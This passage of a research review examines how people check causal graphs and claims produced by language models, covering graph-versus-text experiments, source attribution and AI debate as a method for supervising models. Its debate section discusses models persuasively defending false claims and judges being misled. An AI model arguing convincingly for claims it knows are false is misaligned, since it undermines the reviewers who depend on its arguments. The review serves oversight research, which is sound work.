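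The searches were not about causes, and this qualitative study can't show how much of this trust came from the diagrams. A causal graph could still mislead reviewers in a similar way if they look less closely at arrows they already expect.

### What the experts said

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed three experts from their own university, who work in health policy, exposure science and environmental epidemiology. Each received a graph about opioid deaths with two unresolved lines and one arrow pointing the wrong way. All three corrected the graph and then suggested further factors.

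The experts valued CausalChat mainly as a source of ideas. The health policy expert expected withdrawal treatment to be a step between opioid dispensing and opioid deaths, and found it among the proposed mediators. The epidemiologist would use the tool to plan what data to collect and which papers to read. The exposure scientist distrusted graphs inferred from data alone, and preferred to build the graph with GPT-4's help, then use data to estimate the size of each effect.

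The exposure scientist also pointed out that social and economic variables often affect each other, which a DAG cannot show. CausalChat splits the graph into two versions, one for each direction of effect. This avoids loops, but unlike a graph with a separate node for each variable at each time, it doesn't show how the two effects follow one another.

In the 2024 paper, the health policy expert and the epidemiologist complained that CausalChat gives no citations and that users cannot see how GPT-4 gets from the literature to a causal claim. They also feared that GPT-4 might not distinguish rigorous studies from poor ones. A trained scientist could filter out the weak work, but other users might treat the graph as the final truth. The health policy expert therefore suggested a warning that some arrows may be missing or point the wrong way.

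The 2025 version rewords the complaint to concern the *quality* of the citations, and describes CausalChat as aiming to provide them. It still lists the lack of reliable citations among the tool's limitations.

### Evidence from outside the model

Without reliable citations, GPT-4 generates both the claim and the reasons for believing it. If it has learned something false about opioids, the same mistake can affect the ratings, the proposed mediators and the justifications. So a reviewer who checks a long bar by reading its justification is only comparing one GPT-4 output with another.

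Asking a second model to review the causal links is a partial remedy. In *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025), one model proposed links and another reviewed them. Both accepted an arrow from physical activity to sleep quality, the only arrow that was not statistically significant when the researchers fitted the graph to data. The arrow may still be correct, since a small sample can miss a real effect. But models that learned from similar text can share a mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that a link is real.

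*Marrying LLMs with Domain Expert Validation for Causal Graph Generation*, a 2023 workshop paper by Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, proposes having an expert choose among several candidate graphs. Four algorithms each infer a graph from the same data, a language model works out the directions of the arrows, and statistical software tests the resulting effects. The expert receives the candidates with the test results and the model's explanations. An arrow that appears in only one candidate is an obvious place to look for errors. Castelnovo and colleagues did not test whether experts choose well.

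More recent interfaces attach source material to the graph. Vossler, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings*, built one for a San Francisco hospital that wanted to know which changes would shorten patients' stays. GPT-5-mini reads a patient's records and draws a graph of events such as a scan, its report and the discharge, with an arrow wherever one event can't happen until another has. The model must quote from the records, and the reviewer sees the graph alongside the model's reasoning and the patient's timeline.

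Five experts, all of whom co-wrote the paper, gave 243 verdicts on arrows in these graphs. They endorsed 92% and 94% of the model's arrows for the two proposed changes they reviewed. The model had drawn 80% and 86% of the arrows the experts wanted, so omissions were more common than false arrows. The experts worked from events the model had already extracted, so they could have overlooked an event missing from the graph. In 19 of 24 cases, their corrections did not change the estimated time saved. These arrows are easier to check than general claims about health, because a patient's notes often explain why one event followed another.

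*VArify* (2026) is a tool for checking a model's answers about food science. It shows a graph of foods, chemicals and diseases. If a relationship in the graph comes from the literature, the reviewer can open it to see the source and the supporting sentence. The tool's database links foods to chemicals and chemicals to diseases, but never foods directly to diseases, so a reviewer checking a claim that a food affects a disease has to inspect both links.

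*CausalAgent* lets users zoom in on its graph and move the points around. *Human-Guided Causal Knowledge Injection for Virtual Cells* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a tool for biologists who study gene activity. A biologist changes one variable and sees which others the graph predicts will change as a result. An implausible prediction can expose a wrong arrow that looked reasonable on its own, and the biologist can then delete it. This graph comes from data, but the same check would work on a language model's graph if there were data to estimate the effects.

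Source material helps reviewers less with spotting omissions. *EVis+* (2026), a tool for the geosciences, derives hypotheses from papers the researcher has chosen and shows the evidence before the researcher saves any findings. Seven researchers tried it. The only novice was willing to use it, but was the least inclined of the seven to recommend it to junior researchers, because it was hard to validate the tool's insights and to notice what was missing.

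## Do people catch more errors in a graph than in text?

People catch more errors in a graph than in plain text when they check logic puzzles and school arithmetic, but there is no good evidence yet that this holds for causal claims. Two controlled experiments, both presented at conferences in 2026, gave people wrong answers to catch, but neither involved claims about cause and effect. Experiments with causal diagrams have measured other things, such as the quality of people's decisions or their trust in the diagram. The CausalChat study had six students, which is too few to settle the question.

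### Logic puzzles and picture puzzles

In the *Graphionale* experiment, 204 people in the US each worked on 15 puzzles with explanations written by GPT-5.4. Some people had verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. Others had visual puzzles, in which they chose the missing picture in a grid of patterns. Within each group, some people read the explanations as text with headings and bullet points, while others saw the same content as an argument graph. The boxes in an argument graph contain premises and conclusions, and the arrows mean "supports" or "counts against", not "causes".

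Participants gave their own answer, saw the explanation, and then gave a final answer. In five of the 15 puzzles, the explanation supported a wrong answer. The researchers used these five to measure over-trust, the share of the model's wrong answers that a reviewer accepts. Someone whose final answer matches the model's in two of the five has an over-trust of 40%.

Over-trust alone can be misleading, because a reviewer who rejects every answer gets a perfect score of zero. The researchers therefore also measured under-trust, the share of the model's correct answers that a reviewer rejects, and error correction, the share of its wrong answers that a reviewer replaces with the right one. The table gives the difference between graph and text in percentage points.

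| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Hard verbal puzzles only | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | −14.4 | −19.9 | not significant |
| Error correction | +12.7 | +18.2 | −23.3 |
| Under-trust | not significant | not significant | +18.6 |

Over-trust fell by 14.4 points, which means that each person accepted, on average, about 0.7 fewer wrong answers out of five. The benefit appeared only on hard puzzles, but just one of the five wrong explanations was for an easy puzzle, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit on easy ones.

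The graph improved people's decisions overall by less than the fall in over-trust suggests. On hard verbal puzzles, the share of explanations that people rightly accepted or rejected rose by 5.7 points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064). Four of the ten hard puzzles had wrong explanations, so the fall in over-trust alone should have raised this share by about 8 points. The gap implies that people with the graph also rejected correct answers more often, by about 4 points. Some of the fall in over-trust may therefore come from general suspicion, but not all of it can, because people with the graph also found the right answer more often after seeing a wrong explanation.

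In the visual puzzles, the graph made people worse at correcting errors and more likely to reject correct answers. They also spent less time on each puzzle with the graph (28 seconds) than with text (37 seconds). The researchers' explanation is that the graph turned visual patterns into abstract statements, which people had to match to the pictures while keeping track of the graph.

A developer who chose between graph and text by user satisfaction would have picked the less effective format for both verbal and visual puzzles. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the graph was 0.76 points lower than with text for verbal puzzles and 0.74 points higher for visual ones. Each person saw only one format, so nobody chose between the two.

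### Planted errors in arithmetic

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues asked 125 university students to review ten solutions each to school maths problems. Students decided whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Each student saw the solutions in one of four formats: plain text, interactive text, interactive program code or an interactive graph. The interactive formats added a summary of the problem, matching colours for each quantity and buttons for moving through the steps.

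| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who marked every solution as wrong without reading any would have scored 90%, better than any of the four groups. The 85.6% is therefore a poor measure of how well students with the graph could tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

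The figures show that students with the graph caught more errors than students with plain text. The graph group caught at least 84% of the wrong solutions, or more if any student mistook the one correct solution for a wrong one. The plain-text group caught at most 82%, and it reached 82% only if every student made that mistake. But the experiment gives little information about false alarms, since each student saw only one correct solution.

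Finding the wrong step is better evidence, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a guess would usually miss. Scores on this measure were 19 points higher with the graph than with plain text, but they were also 13 points higher with interactive text, which had no graph. The three interactive formats did not differ significantly in the share of correct verdicts. So most of the improvement probably came from the summary, colours and buttons.

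Zhou and colleagues report identical overall test results (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for correct verdicts, wrong steps and response times, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors. They report separate results for the direct comparisons between the graph and plain text, and both accuracy differences are significant.

### Why an arrow is harder to check than a puzzle

A logic puzzle's clues are all a reader needs to check an explanation of its solution. If the explanation puts the red book to the left of the blue one, the reader can see whether that follows from the clues. But to check an arrow from exercise to sleep in a causal graph, the reader has to already know whether exercise affects sleep or look it up, because the arrow gives no evidence for the claim.

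The errors are different too. Before its experiment, *Graphionale* examined 60 explanations that GPT-5.4 had written for wrong answers. Half drew a false conclusion from valid evidence, 43% contained false evidence, and only 17% left out something critical. Omissions are easy to find in a puzzle because the reader can tick off the clues, but nobody has a complete list of the things that might affect both exercise and sleep.

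Omissions also make over-trust harder to measure. Each puzzle explanation supports one answer, which a person accepts or rejects. In a causal graph, a missing arrow is also a claim, so if researchers score only the arrows shown, a reviewer who overlooks a missing confounder can still get a perfect score. A fair test would show people the same causal claims as a graph and as text, include known false arrows and known omissions, and count how many of each people miss. It would also need enough correct claims to measure how often people wrongly reject them.

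A graph might still help people find errors that don't take outside knowledge to spot. Suppose a model's answer is that exercise affects mood only through sleep, but its graph has an arrow straight from exercise to mood. The contradiction is probably easier to see in the graph than in several paragraphs of prose.

Mason's Columbia University thesis offers some support for this. Mason compared causal models presented as text and as diagrams by having people trace causal paths, identify causes and effects, and think of alternative explanations. People did best on most tasks with diagrams of abstract variables, where nothing they knew about the world could help or interfere. When the variables had a real-world context, people with diagrams did about as well as people with text. In a later study, people made more errors when words replaced the arrowheads.

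### How people judge complete causal graphs

*Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (Constantinou, Kitson and Zanga, 2024) describes a questionnaire in which participants rated the accuracy of causal graphs and guessed where each graph came from. The questionnaire did not include text versions of the graphs for comparison. It covered five subjects: football matches, COVID-19 in the UK, property investment, childhood diarrhoea in India, and violent reoffending by prisoners with mental illness. For each subject, experts drew one graph, algorithms produced another, and GPT-4 Turbo produced a third from only the variable names.

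GPT-4's graphs received the highest average rating on all five subjects, from 58 to 70 out of 100. The experts' graphs averaged 52 to 70, and the algorithms' graphs 41 to 55. These differences are uncertain, because only 32 of about 1,500 invited people took part and many skipped the larger graphs.

Participants' comments show how they recognised the graphs made by algorithms. Some graphs had arrows pointing in an impossible direction, such as from cannabis use to a person's age. Another arrow ran from watching television to a mother's education, which one participant rejected because the order made no sense. Other graphs had too few arrows. One participant objected that a graph showed only breastfeeding and bottle-feeding as causes of diarrhoea.

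Reviewers can catch errors like these with common knowledge, since nothing can change a person's age. Looking for them may be less useful with newer language models, which rarely reversed an arrow in the test by Saklad and colleagues.

People had more trouble telling the experts' graphs from GPT-4's. On average, they attributed four of the five expert graphs to a language model and three of GPT-4's five graphs to experts. Some relied on appearance. One participant took the symmetry of the experts' football graph as a sign of AI, and another took it as a sign of a human author.

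Reviewers who reject every surprising arrow will sometimes reject a correct one. One participant thought the experts' COVID-19 graph was the worst of the three and was sure that no human could have drawn it, citing as an example an arrow from COVID-19 deaths to the uptake of second vaccine doses. But news of deaths could persuade people to get vaccinated, so the arrow may be correct.

Constantinou and colleagues had no known correct graphs to compare against, so the ratings measure how plausible the graphs looked. GPT-4's graphs may have been more accurate than the experts', or they may just have matched what most people expect. A reviewer also can't easily tell an accurate graph from one that only matches expectations.

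### Correct diagrams and familiar topics

People can also make worse decisions with a correct causal diagram than with no diagram. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) asked 1,718 Americans what a new student should do to avoid gaining weight. The right answer was to maintain a healthy diet. *Causal information changes how we reason* (Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues, 2025) asked 337 people four questions about weight, diabetes and saving for retirement. In both studies, some people saw correct causal information as text, some saw it as a diagram, and some saw neither.

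| Right answers | No information | Text | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 88.8% | 82.7% | 80.1% |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | 61.6% | 53.5% | 50.1% |

The difference between text and diagram was not significant in either study, but people given either one did significantly worse than people given no information. The studies show that drawing causal information as a diagram doesn't make it easier to use when people already have views on the subject. They didn't measure how well people catch errors, because they tested decisions and none of the information was false.

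Diagrams can help people who are new to a topic. In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked participants how a man with type 2 diabetes could avoid needing insulin. Among people without diabetes, 87% answered correctly with a diagram and 70% without one. Among the 23 people with type 2 diabetes, 50% answered correctly with a diagram and 62% without one, but this group was too small to draw a conclusion.

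Confidence followed a similar pattern. When the researchers repeated the experiments, the share of people without diabetes who felt very confident about the diabetes question rose from 42% to 69% with the diagram. On the more familiar weight question, the share who felt very confident fell from 83% to 70%. The added confidence on the diabetes question was justified because the diagram was correct. A wrong diagram might make people who are new to a topic just as confident, since they have little knowledge to compare it with.

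In the 2025 study, people did best when they relied entirely on either the information provided or their own knowledge. They had trouble when the information only partly matched what they believed. This is a problem for reviewers, whose job is to compare a model's claims with what they already know.

### Missing causes and trust

*Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger* (Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh, 2022) reports an experiment that comes close to testing whether people notice missing arrows. The 150 participants saw causal diagrams on eight topics, such as why hair turns grey. Some diagrams were complete, and others lacked either the cause mentioned most often in an earlier survey (ageing, for grey hair) or the one mentioned least often (illness).

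On a scale from 0 to 6, people gave the complete diagrams an average trust rating of 4.27. The rating fell to 3.95 when the best-known cause was missing but rose to 4.50 when the least-known cause was missing. Both differences were statistically significant. People also rated the diagrams without the least-known cause as easier to understand and a better fit with what they knew.

A reviewer will probably become suspicious of a graph that omits an obvious cause, but may trust a graph more if it omits an obscure one. Reviewers most need help with obscure confounders, like the two that Rodrigues and colleagues learned of only from their workshop. Adding a real but unfamiliar confounder could therefore make a tool's graph more accurate but less trusted.

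People were less concerned when a step was missing from a chain. In a second experiment, Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh removed either the first cause in a chain or the last step before the effect, and concluded that this does not harm people's opinion of a diagram. People most often explained that the rest of the diagram implied the missing part. That is often reasonable, but a reviewer who fills in missing steps automatically may not notice when a graph shows an indirect effect as a direct one.

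### Does drawing an arrow make a claim more convincing?

Research on how people see causes in pictures mostly concerns data charts, such as bar charts and scatter plots, which have no causal arrows. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (2024) reviews this work and concludes that people tend to see causes in several common types of chart that show only correlations. For *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (2024), researchers asked people about pairs of variables with and without charts. People assumed that some pairs were causally related before they saw any data, and these assumptions affected how they read the charts and how confident they were.

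These results may not apply to causal graphs. Readers of a correlation chart infer a causal claim themselves, while readers of a causal graph judge an explicit claim made by someone else. If prior beliefs similarly affect how people read causal graphs, people will question true arrows that surprise them, as may have happened with the vaccination arrow.

A graph's layout may also affect how people read it. *Once Upon A Time In Visualization* (2020) cites evidence that several arrows meeting at one variable can change how an analyst perceives indirect effects. It is unclear whether people find a false claim more convincing as an arrow than as a sentence.

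### Using a graph and text together

A trial from September 2026 used causal graphs but did not compare them with text. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 240 people in China received the same graphs about private tutoring and interest rates. Half also received a direct explanation of each graph, and the other half received a story with the same facts. The participants then answered six questions, such as whether to adjust for a mediator when estimating a total effect.

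People given the story answered 91.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.9% for people given the direct explanation. The main statistical analysis could not rule out that the two were equally good. The researchers had reviewed the graphs in advance and treated them as correct, so the trial tested whether people understood a graph, not whether they could find mistakes in it.

The second part of the study is more informative about how people use each format. Another 24 people, none with more than introductory knowledge of causal inference, could switch freely between a graph, a direct explanation and a story. All 24 used the graph or its values to see how things were connected. Twenty then used the direct explanation to check the direction of an effect, the conditions attached to it, or a particular step. One participant could not tell from an arrow whether the effect was positive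 or negative. Seventeen had trouble with multiple causes or competing paths, or wanted to hold some variables constant.

The story helped some participants understand why unfamiliar variables were connected, but seven found its characters and plot distracting. Reviewers may therefore do better with both a graph of the overall structure and a short, precise text for each arrow than with either alone, although Deng and colleagues did not test this. Fourteen participants checked the system's explanations against another format, their own experience or outside evidence. One whose experience contradicted the system's explanation looked for third-party evidence, which neither the graph nor the texts could provide.

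## Does having models argue both sides help a reviewer decide?

People usually judge disputed factual claims somewhat better after reading a debate between two models. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, their accuracy rose by about 4 to 16 percentage points. No participants were asked to judge an arrow in a causal graph, though, so it is uncertain how much debate would help with that task. Researchers have also built systems in which models debate causal questions without a human judge, but these are designed to make the final answer more accurate, not to help a reviewer judge it.

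### A debate about one arrow

A debate starts with a proposition that is either true or false, such as "exercise affects mood directly, not only through sleep". One model argues for it and another against it, regardless of which side each would choose itself. They write opening arguments and reply to each other for a few rounds, and then a person or a third model judges whether the proposition is true. If a model judges, a reviewer can still read the transcript.

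In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having models argue both sides of a question as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. The method rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) applies a different method to causal graphs, called formal argumentation, which combines claims by logical rules.

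In a hypothetical debate, the model arguing for a direct arrow from exercise to mood cites surveys that compare people who sleep equally well. Those who exercise are in a better mood, which should not happen if exercise works only through sleep. The opposing model should respond that free time could be a confounder. People with plenty of it exercise more, and it may also improve their mood by making life less stressful. The surveys could then show the same difference even if exercise had no direct effect on mood.

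The first model might reply that some trials randomly assigned people to exercise, so that free time was about equal in both groups, and that mood improved before anyone had slept. The opposing model might object that exercise classes provide company, which improves mood. Company is a mediator here, not a confounder, because people get it by joining the class. Since company is not in the graph, its effect counts as part of the direct effect of exercise. A judge who treats this objection like the one about free time could reject a correct arrow.

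A reviewer who reads the transcript learns that free time might matter and what kind of study would rule it out. But the transcript doesn't prove that the trials exist, so the reviewer still has to look them up.

Judges may favour the side that speaks last. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore had both models write each round at the same time and prepared every debate in both orders.

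### Debates without a human judge

The simplest system for debating causal graphs has no rebuttals. Sng, Zhang and Mueller (2024), in *A Novel Approach to Eliminating Hallucinations in Large Language Model-Assisted Causal Discovery*, started with a graph of nine variables related to life expectancy. For each of its 18 edges, they asked ten questions of the kind used in CausalChat. One model had a planted text with the claim that the first variable strongly affects the second and not the reverse, and another model had a text with the opposite claim. A third model, the arbiter, read both models' answers and gave the final ratings.

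Sng and colleagues counted a "hallucination" whenever the ratings for an edge contradicted each other. This happened for 12.5% of edges on average across four line-ups of GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Six models working alone averaged 50%, or 13.9% when they could retrieve a text that listed the graph's edges.

Debate looks better in these averages than it should because the arbiter was always GPT-4 or Gemini, the two most consistent models, while the 13.9% for retrieval includes much weaker ones. Working alone, GPT-4 and Gemini each contradicted itself on only 27.8% of edges. For the three models that took part in the debates, the contradiction rate with retrieval was 5.6%, or one edge in 18, so retrieval did better than debate on the same models.

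Consistent ratings can still be wrong, as in CausalChat. Sng and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show that debate identifies the correct causal direction, and they suggest repeating the test on a graph with known answers.

Le, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Causal Discovery Using Large Language Models*, did use graphs with known answers. Their system, MAC, first has models debate which causal discovery algorithm suits the data. It runs the winning algorithm and turns the resulting graph into sentences. Three models then debate the whole graph, using those sentences and a description of the variables:

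- The affirmative model proposes a graph.
- The negative model criticises it and proposes a rival graph. Its instructions are to make the rival as different as possible while following the same causal principles.
- The judge gives one point for each difference between the graphs to whichever side fits the description better. The differences can be in which variables are connected, in where two arrows meet at a common effect, or in the direction of other arrows.

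The graph with more points wins, and the negative side wins ties. Because a graph wins as a whole, it can include arrows that lost their own point, so a reviewer should read the judge's scoring as well as the final graph. An arrow that appears in both graphs or in neither earns no points, so the judge never examines it. MAC also doesn't add hidden confounders to the graph, so if free time isn't on the list of variables, neither side can draw it.

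The paper's 2026 revision compares MAC with five statistical algorithms and four methods based on language models, using three measures of accuracy on each of five datasets. MAC came first in ten of the 15 comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, nine with DeepSeek-R1 and seven with GPT-4o. It reproduced the Earthquake graph perfectly, but Srivastava and colleagues found that GPT-4 could recall that graph. Le and colleagues accept that memorisation may explain part of MAC's performance.

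Removing the negative model and the judge is a better test of debate itself. Without them, MAC cost about half as much and did about equally well on the small Earthquake and Cancer graphs. On harder graphs, the full debate sometimes did much better. For example, it raised F1 from 0.36 to 0.79 with GPT-4o on a six-variable graph about travel habits, and from 0.49 to 0.65 with DeepSeek-R1 on the 20-variable Child graph. Extra rounds of debate did not help, and on two datasets they made the graph worse. The full system used 16 to 25 times as much text as the standard methods.

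*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) uses two models and no judge. One model answers a question and the other checks the answer. If they disagree, they exchange up to two more messages, and either may change its answer. The models were Qwen3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025. They answered the 10,112 questions in CLadder, which describe the causal graph in the prompt.

One of their examples shows how such an exchange can help a reader. Talent and effort both help students get into elite institutions, and among admitted students the two have a correlation of −0.66. When asked whether talent affects effort, DeepSeek-R1 answered yes because the correlation was substantial. Qwen3 objected that looking only at admitted students creates the correlation, because a less talented student has to work harder to get in. DeepSeek-R1 then correctly changed its answer to no.

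| Model | All questions, before → after debate | Counterfactual questions, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.0% → 87.5% | 67.9% → 80.0% |
| Qwen3 | 84.2% → 89.4% | 71.5% → 80.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 gained more than it would have by copying Qwen3's first answers. But Vamosi and Forkert did not test whether a model would gain as much by checking its own work. Clarke and colleagues' simple classifier also did about as well on CLadder using only surface features, and GPT-5.5 did better without debate. Because the questions supply the graph, CRAwDAD tests reasoning from the graph, not whether the graph is correct.

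Models can also debate conflicting sources. In *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), GPT-4o checks health claims against web articles and holds a debate only if the articles don't clearly agree. Adding the debate raised F1 by 3.1 points on one set of claims and 8.1 on another. The full system beat an earlier fact-checking method by only 0.8 and 1.4 points.

Debate doesn't always make model judges more accurate. Carro and colleagues had several models judge debates about science and technology. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% before the debates to 90.4% after them. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A reviewer who sees only a model judge's verdict after a debate may therefore be worse off than one who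 sees the answer the model gave beforehand.

### Experiments with human judges

Two studies from 2022 found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then found a large benefit when GPT-4 Turbo played both debaters. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Software checked every quotation against the story, so the judges knew which ones were genuine.

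People answered 60% of the questions correctly without help and 88% after a debate. They answered 78% correctly after questioning a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The researchers chose the 21 judges from 30 candidates, based on how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their decisions.

People are more likely to have strong opinions about health than about an unfamiliar story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. Some claims were causal, such as that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the prognosis of hospital patients. Others described associations, such as the higher risk of severe illness among pregnant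 women.

People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, and fell slightly with a single adviser. When people started with the right answer and the single adviser argued against it, only 49.3% still had it at the end. Among people with sceptical views, accuracy was 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with the single adviser, a difference that was not statistically significant.

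The comparison between debate and the single adviser has its own confounder. All 68 participants worked with the single adviser first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These people were also more practised by then. Accuracy at the start was similar in both groups of sessions, but more careful readers may gain more from any kind of help. The 6.9-point rise during the debates is therefore more informative than the final 10-point gap between the two methods.

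Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning each person to only one condition. They recruited 507 people for five conditions and used a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5. The claims concerned ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic.

| Study | Debate, before → after | Single adviser, before → after |
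|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

For Khan and colleagues, "before" is the accuracy of people who answered without help.

The 16-point rise in the last row is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it probably exaggerates the benefit. The debate group began at 41.3%, while the other four groups began between 50% and 52%, and a group that starts unusually low by chance will tend to improve anyway. Two of the other groups also read a debate before discussing it. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. The true gain may well be closer to 10 points than to 16. After a debate, people were still wrong about four times in ten.

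The comparison also favours debate because, in all three studies, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and chatbots are usually wrong less often than that. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic situation with 192 people. The questions were hard for non-specialists, and GPT-4 answered 75% of them correctly. Everyone could talk to GPT-4 and knew that it was usually but not always right. Half the people first read its arguments for both possible answers.

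Reading both arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, where a reviewer is most needed. That finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. The arguments also didn't respond to each other.

Studies of one-sided explanations suggest that an opposing debater could help reviewers by pointing out inconsistencies they would otherwise miss. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations increased reliance on a model without making decisions more accurate, and that people who saw only the model's prediction were better at telling when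 to follow it.

It may also help to have several people judge the same debate independently. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy in the group where people talked the debate over, which scored 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

### Can a persuasive model win with a false claim?

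Debate works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Khan and colleagues tested this by making their models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. Model judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when both debaters were, because the extra persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

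These results depended on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell that it was invented. In a debate about exercise and mood, studies would have to serve the same purpose as the quotations, and a reviewer would need to be able to open them. The COVID-19 debaters could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges had no access to either. This may be one reason the benefit was smaller in the COVID-19 experiment, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

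A model can also win a debate through its style and confidence. Vamosi and Forkert noticed that Qwen3 wrote longer and more direct replies than DeepSeek-R1, which a non-expert would probably find more convincing even when they were wrong. Both models were more likely to give in to a more confident opponent. They were also about as confident in their wrong first answers as in their right ones. If one debater concedes, a reviewer should check which argument changed its answer before treating the matter as settled.

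Reviewers who know the model's own answer, and believe the model is usually right, may look for reasons to agree with it. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as someone who has no prior opinion and doesn't know which side matches the model's own answer. A tool could come closer to this by hiding that answer until the reviewer has decided.

### Errors that both sides share

Two models that learned from similar text may both overlook the same confounder. If neither mentions free time, a debate about exercise and mood could look thorough and still miss the main problem. In CRAwDAD, the models accept any answer they agree on at the start, so an error they both make there never leads to a debate.

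Using different models is a partial solution. Vamosi and Forkert chose Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 for this reason, but their version of DeepSeek-R1 was built on Qwen2.5, Qwen3's predecessor. They argue that the changes between Qwen generations make the two models different enough. Assigning sides also helps, because a model then has to look for objections to a claim it would otherwise accept, though it may still miss some.

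Reviewers can raise their own objections if the debate lets them ask questions. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who could ask questions were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript. But those judges knew only what the debaters told them about the story. A sleep specialist who asks about an omitted confounder adds new information, so questions may be more useful in debates about causal graphs.

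### Disputes that need new data

Sometimes the available evidence can't settle the debate, and the correct verdict is that nobody knows yet. Suppose nobody has run a trial of exercise that measured mood before the participants slept. The model arguing for a direct effect can cite only surveys, and the opposing model can only suggest that free time explains the survey results.

Most debate systems don't let the judge conclude that a question is still open. MAC's judge has to choose one of the two graphs, and the people in the experiments chose between two answers, one of which was known to be correct. These experiments therefore don't show whether a debate helps people recognise an open question. A debate might make that harder if the better writer makes a weak case sound conclusive.

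Judges' confidence gives some indication of which verdicts are correct. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 61% of all verdicts after a debate were correct, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Khan and colleagues found that keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and people got 94% of those right. A review tool could treat low-confidence verdicts as undecided and ask each debater what result would change the verdict. In a debate about exercise and mood, both sides might name the same randomised trial, one that measures mood soon after a workout and again after a night's sleep.

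## Can a reviewer follow a claim back to its evidence?

A reviewer can usually open the source that a current model cites, but the source often does not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with web search, 11 of them leading commercial ones. At least 94% of the links from each commercial model worked, but the cited pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. Even a source that supports a causal claim may present an association as a cause.

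### How a system attaches evidence to an arrow

Some systems store evidence with each arrow of a causal graph, so that a reviewer can check one arrow without rereading everything the graph came from. *Structure Over Scale* (Saouda, Bale and colleagues, 2026) describes one from July 2026. GPT-5.4-mini lists variables from a collection of medical texts, such as how well chemotherapy works for one type of lung cancer. It then decides which kinds of variable can affect which others, and draws arrows between specific variables. Each arrow has a description of the mechanism and a confidence score.

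The software links the arrows to passages in two ways:

- **Text matching.** If the model gave a piece of text as evidence for the arrow, the software searches the collection for the first 200 characters of it.
- **Similarity.** The software turns the arrow and its mechanism, for example "exercise → sleep: exercise makes people tired", into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for every passage, and keeps up to two passages that are similar enough to the arrow.

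If *a* and *b* are the two lists of numbers, their similarity is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

This is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and the software requires at least 0.78.

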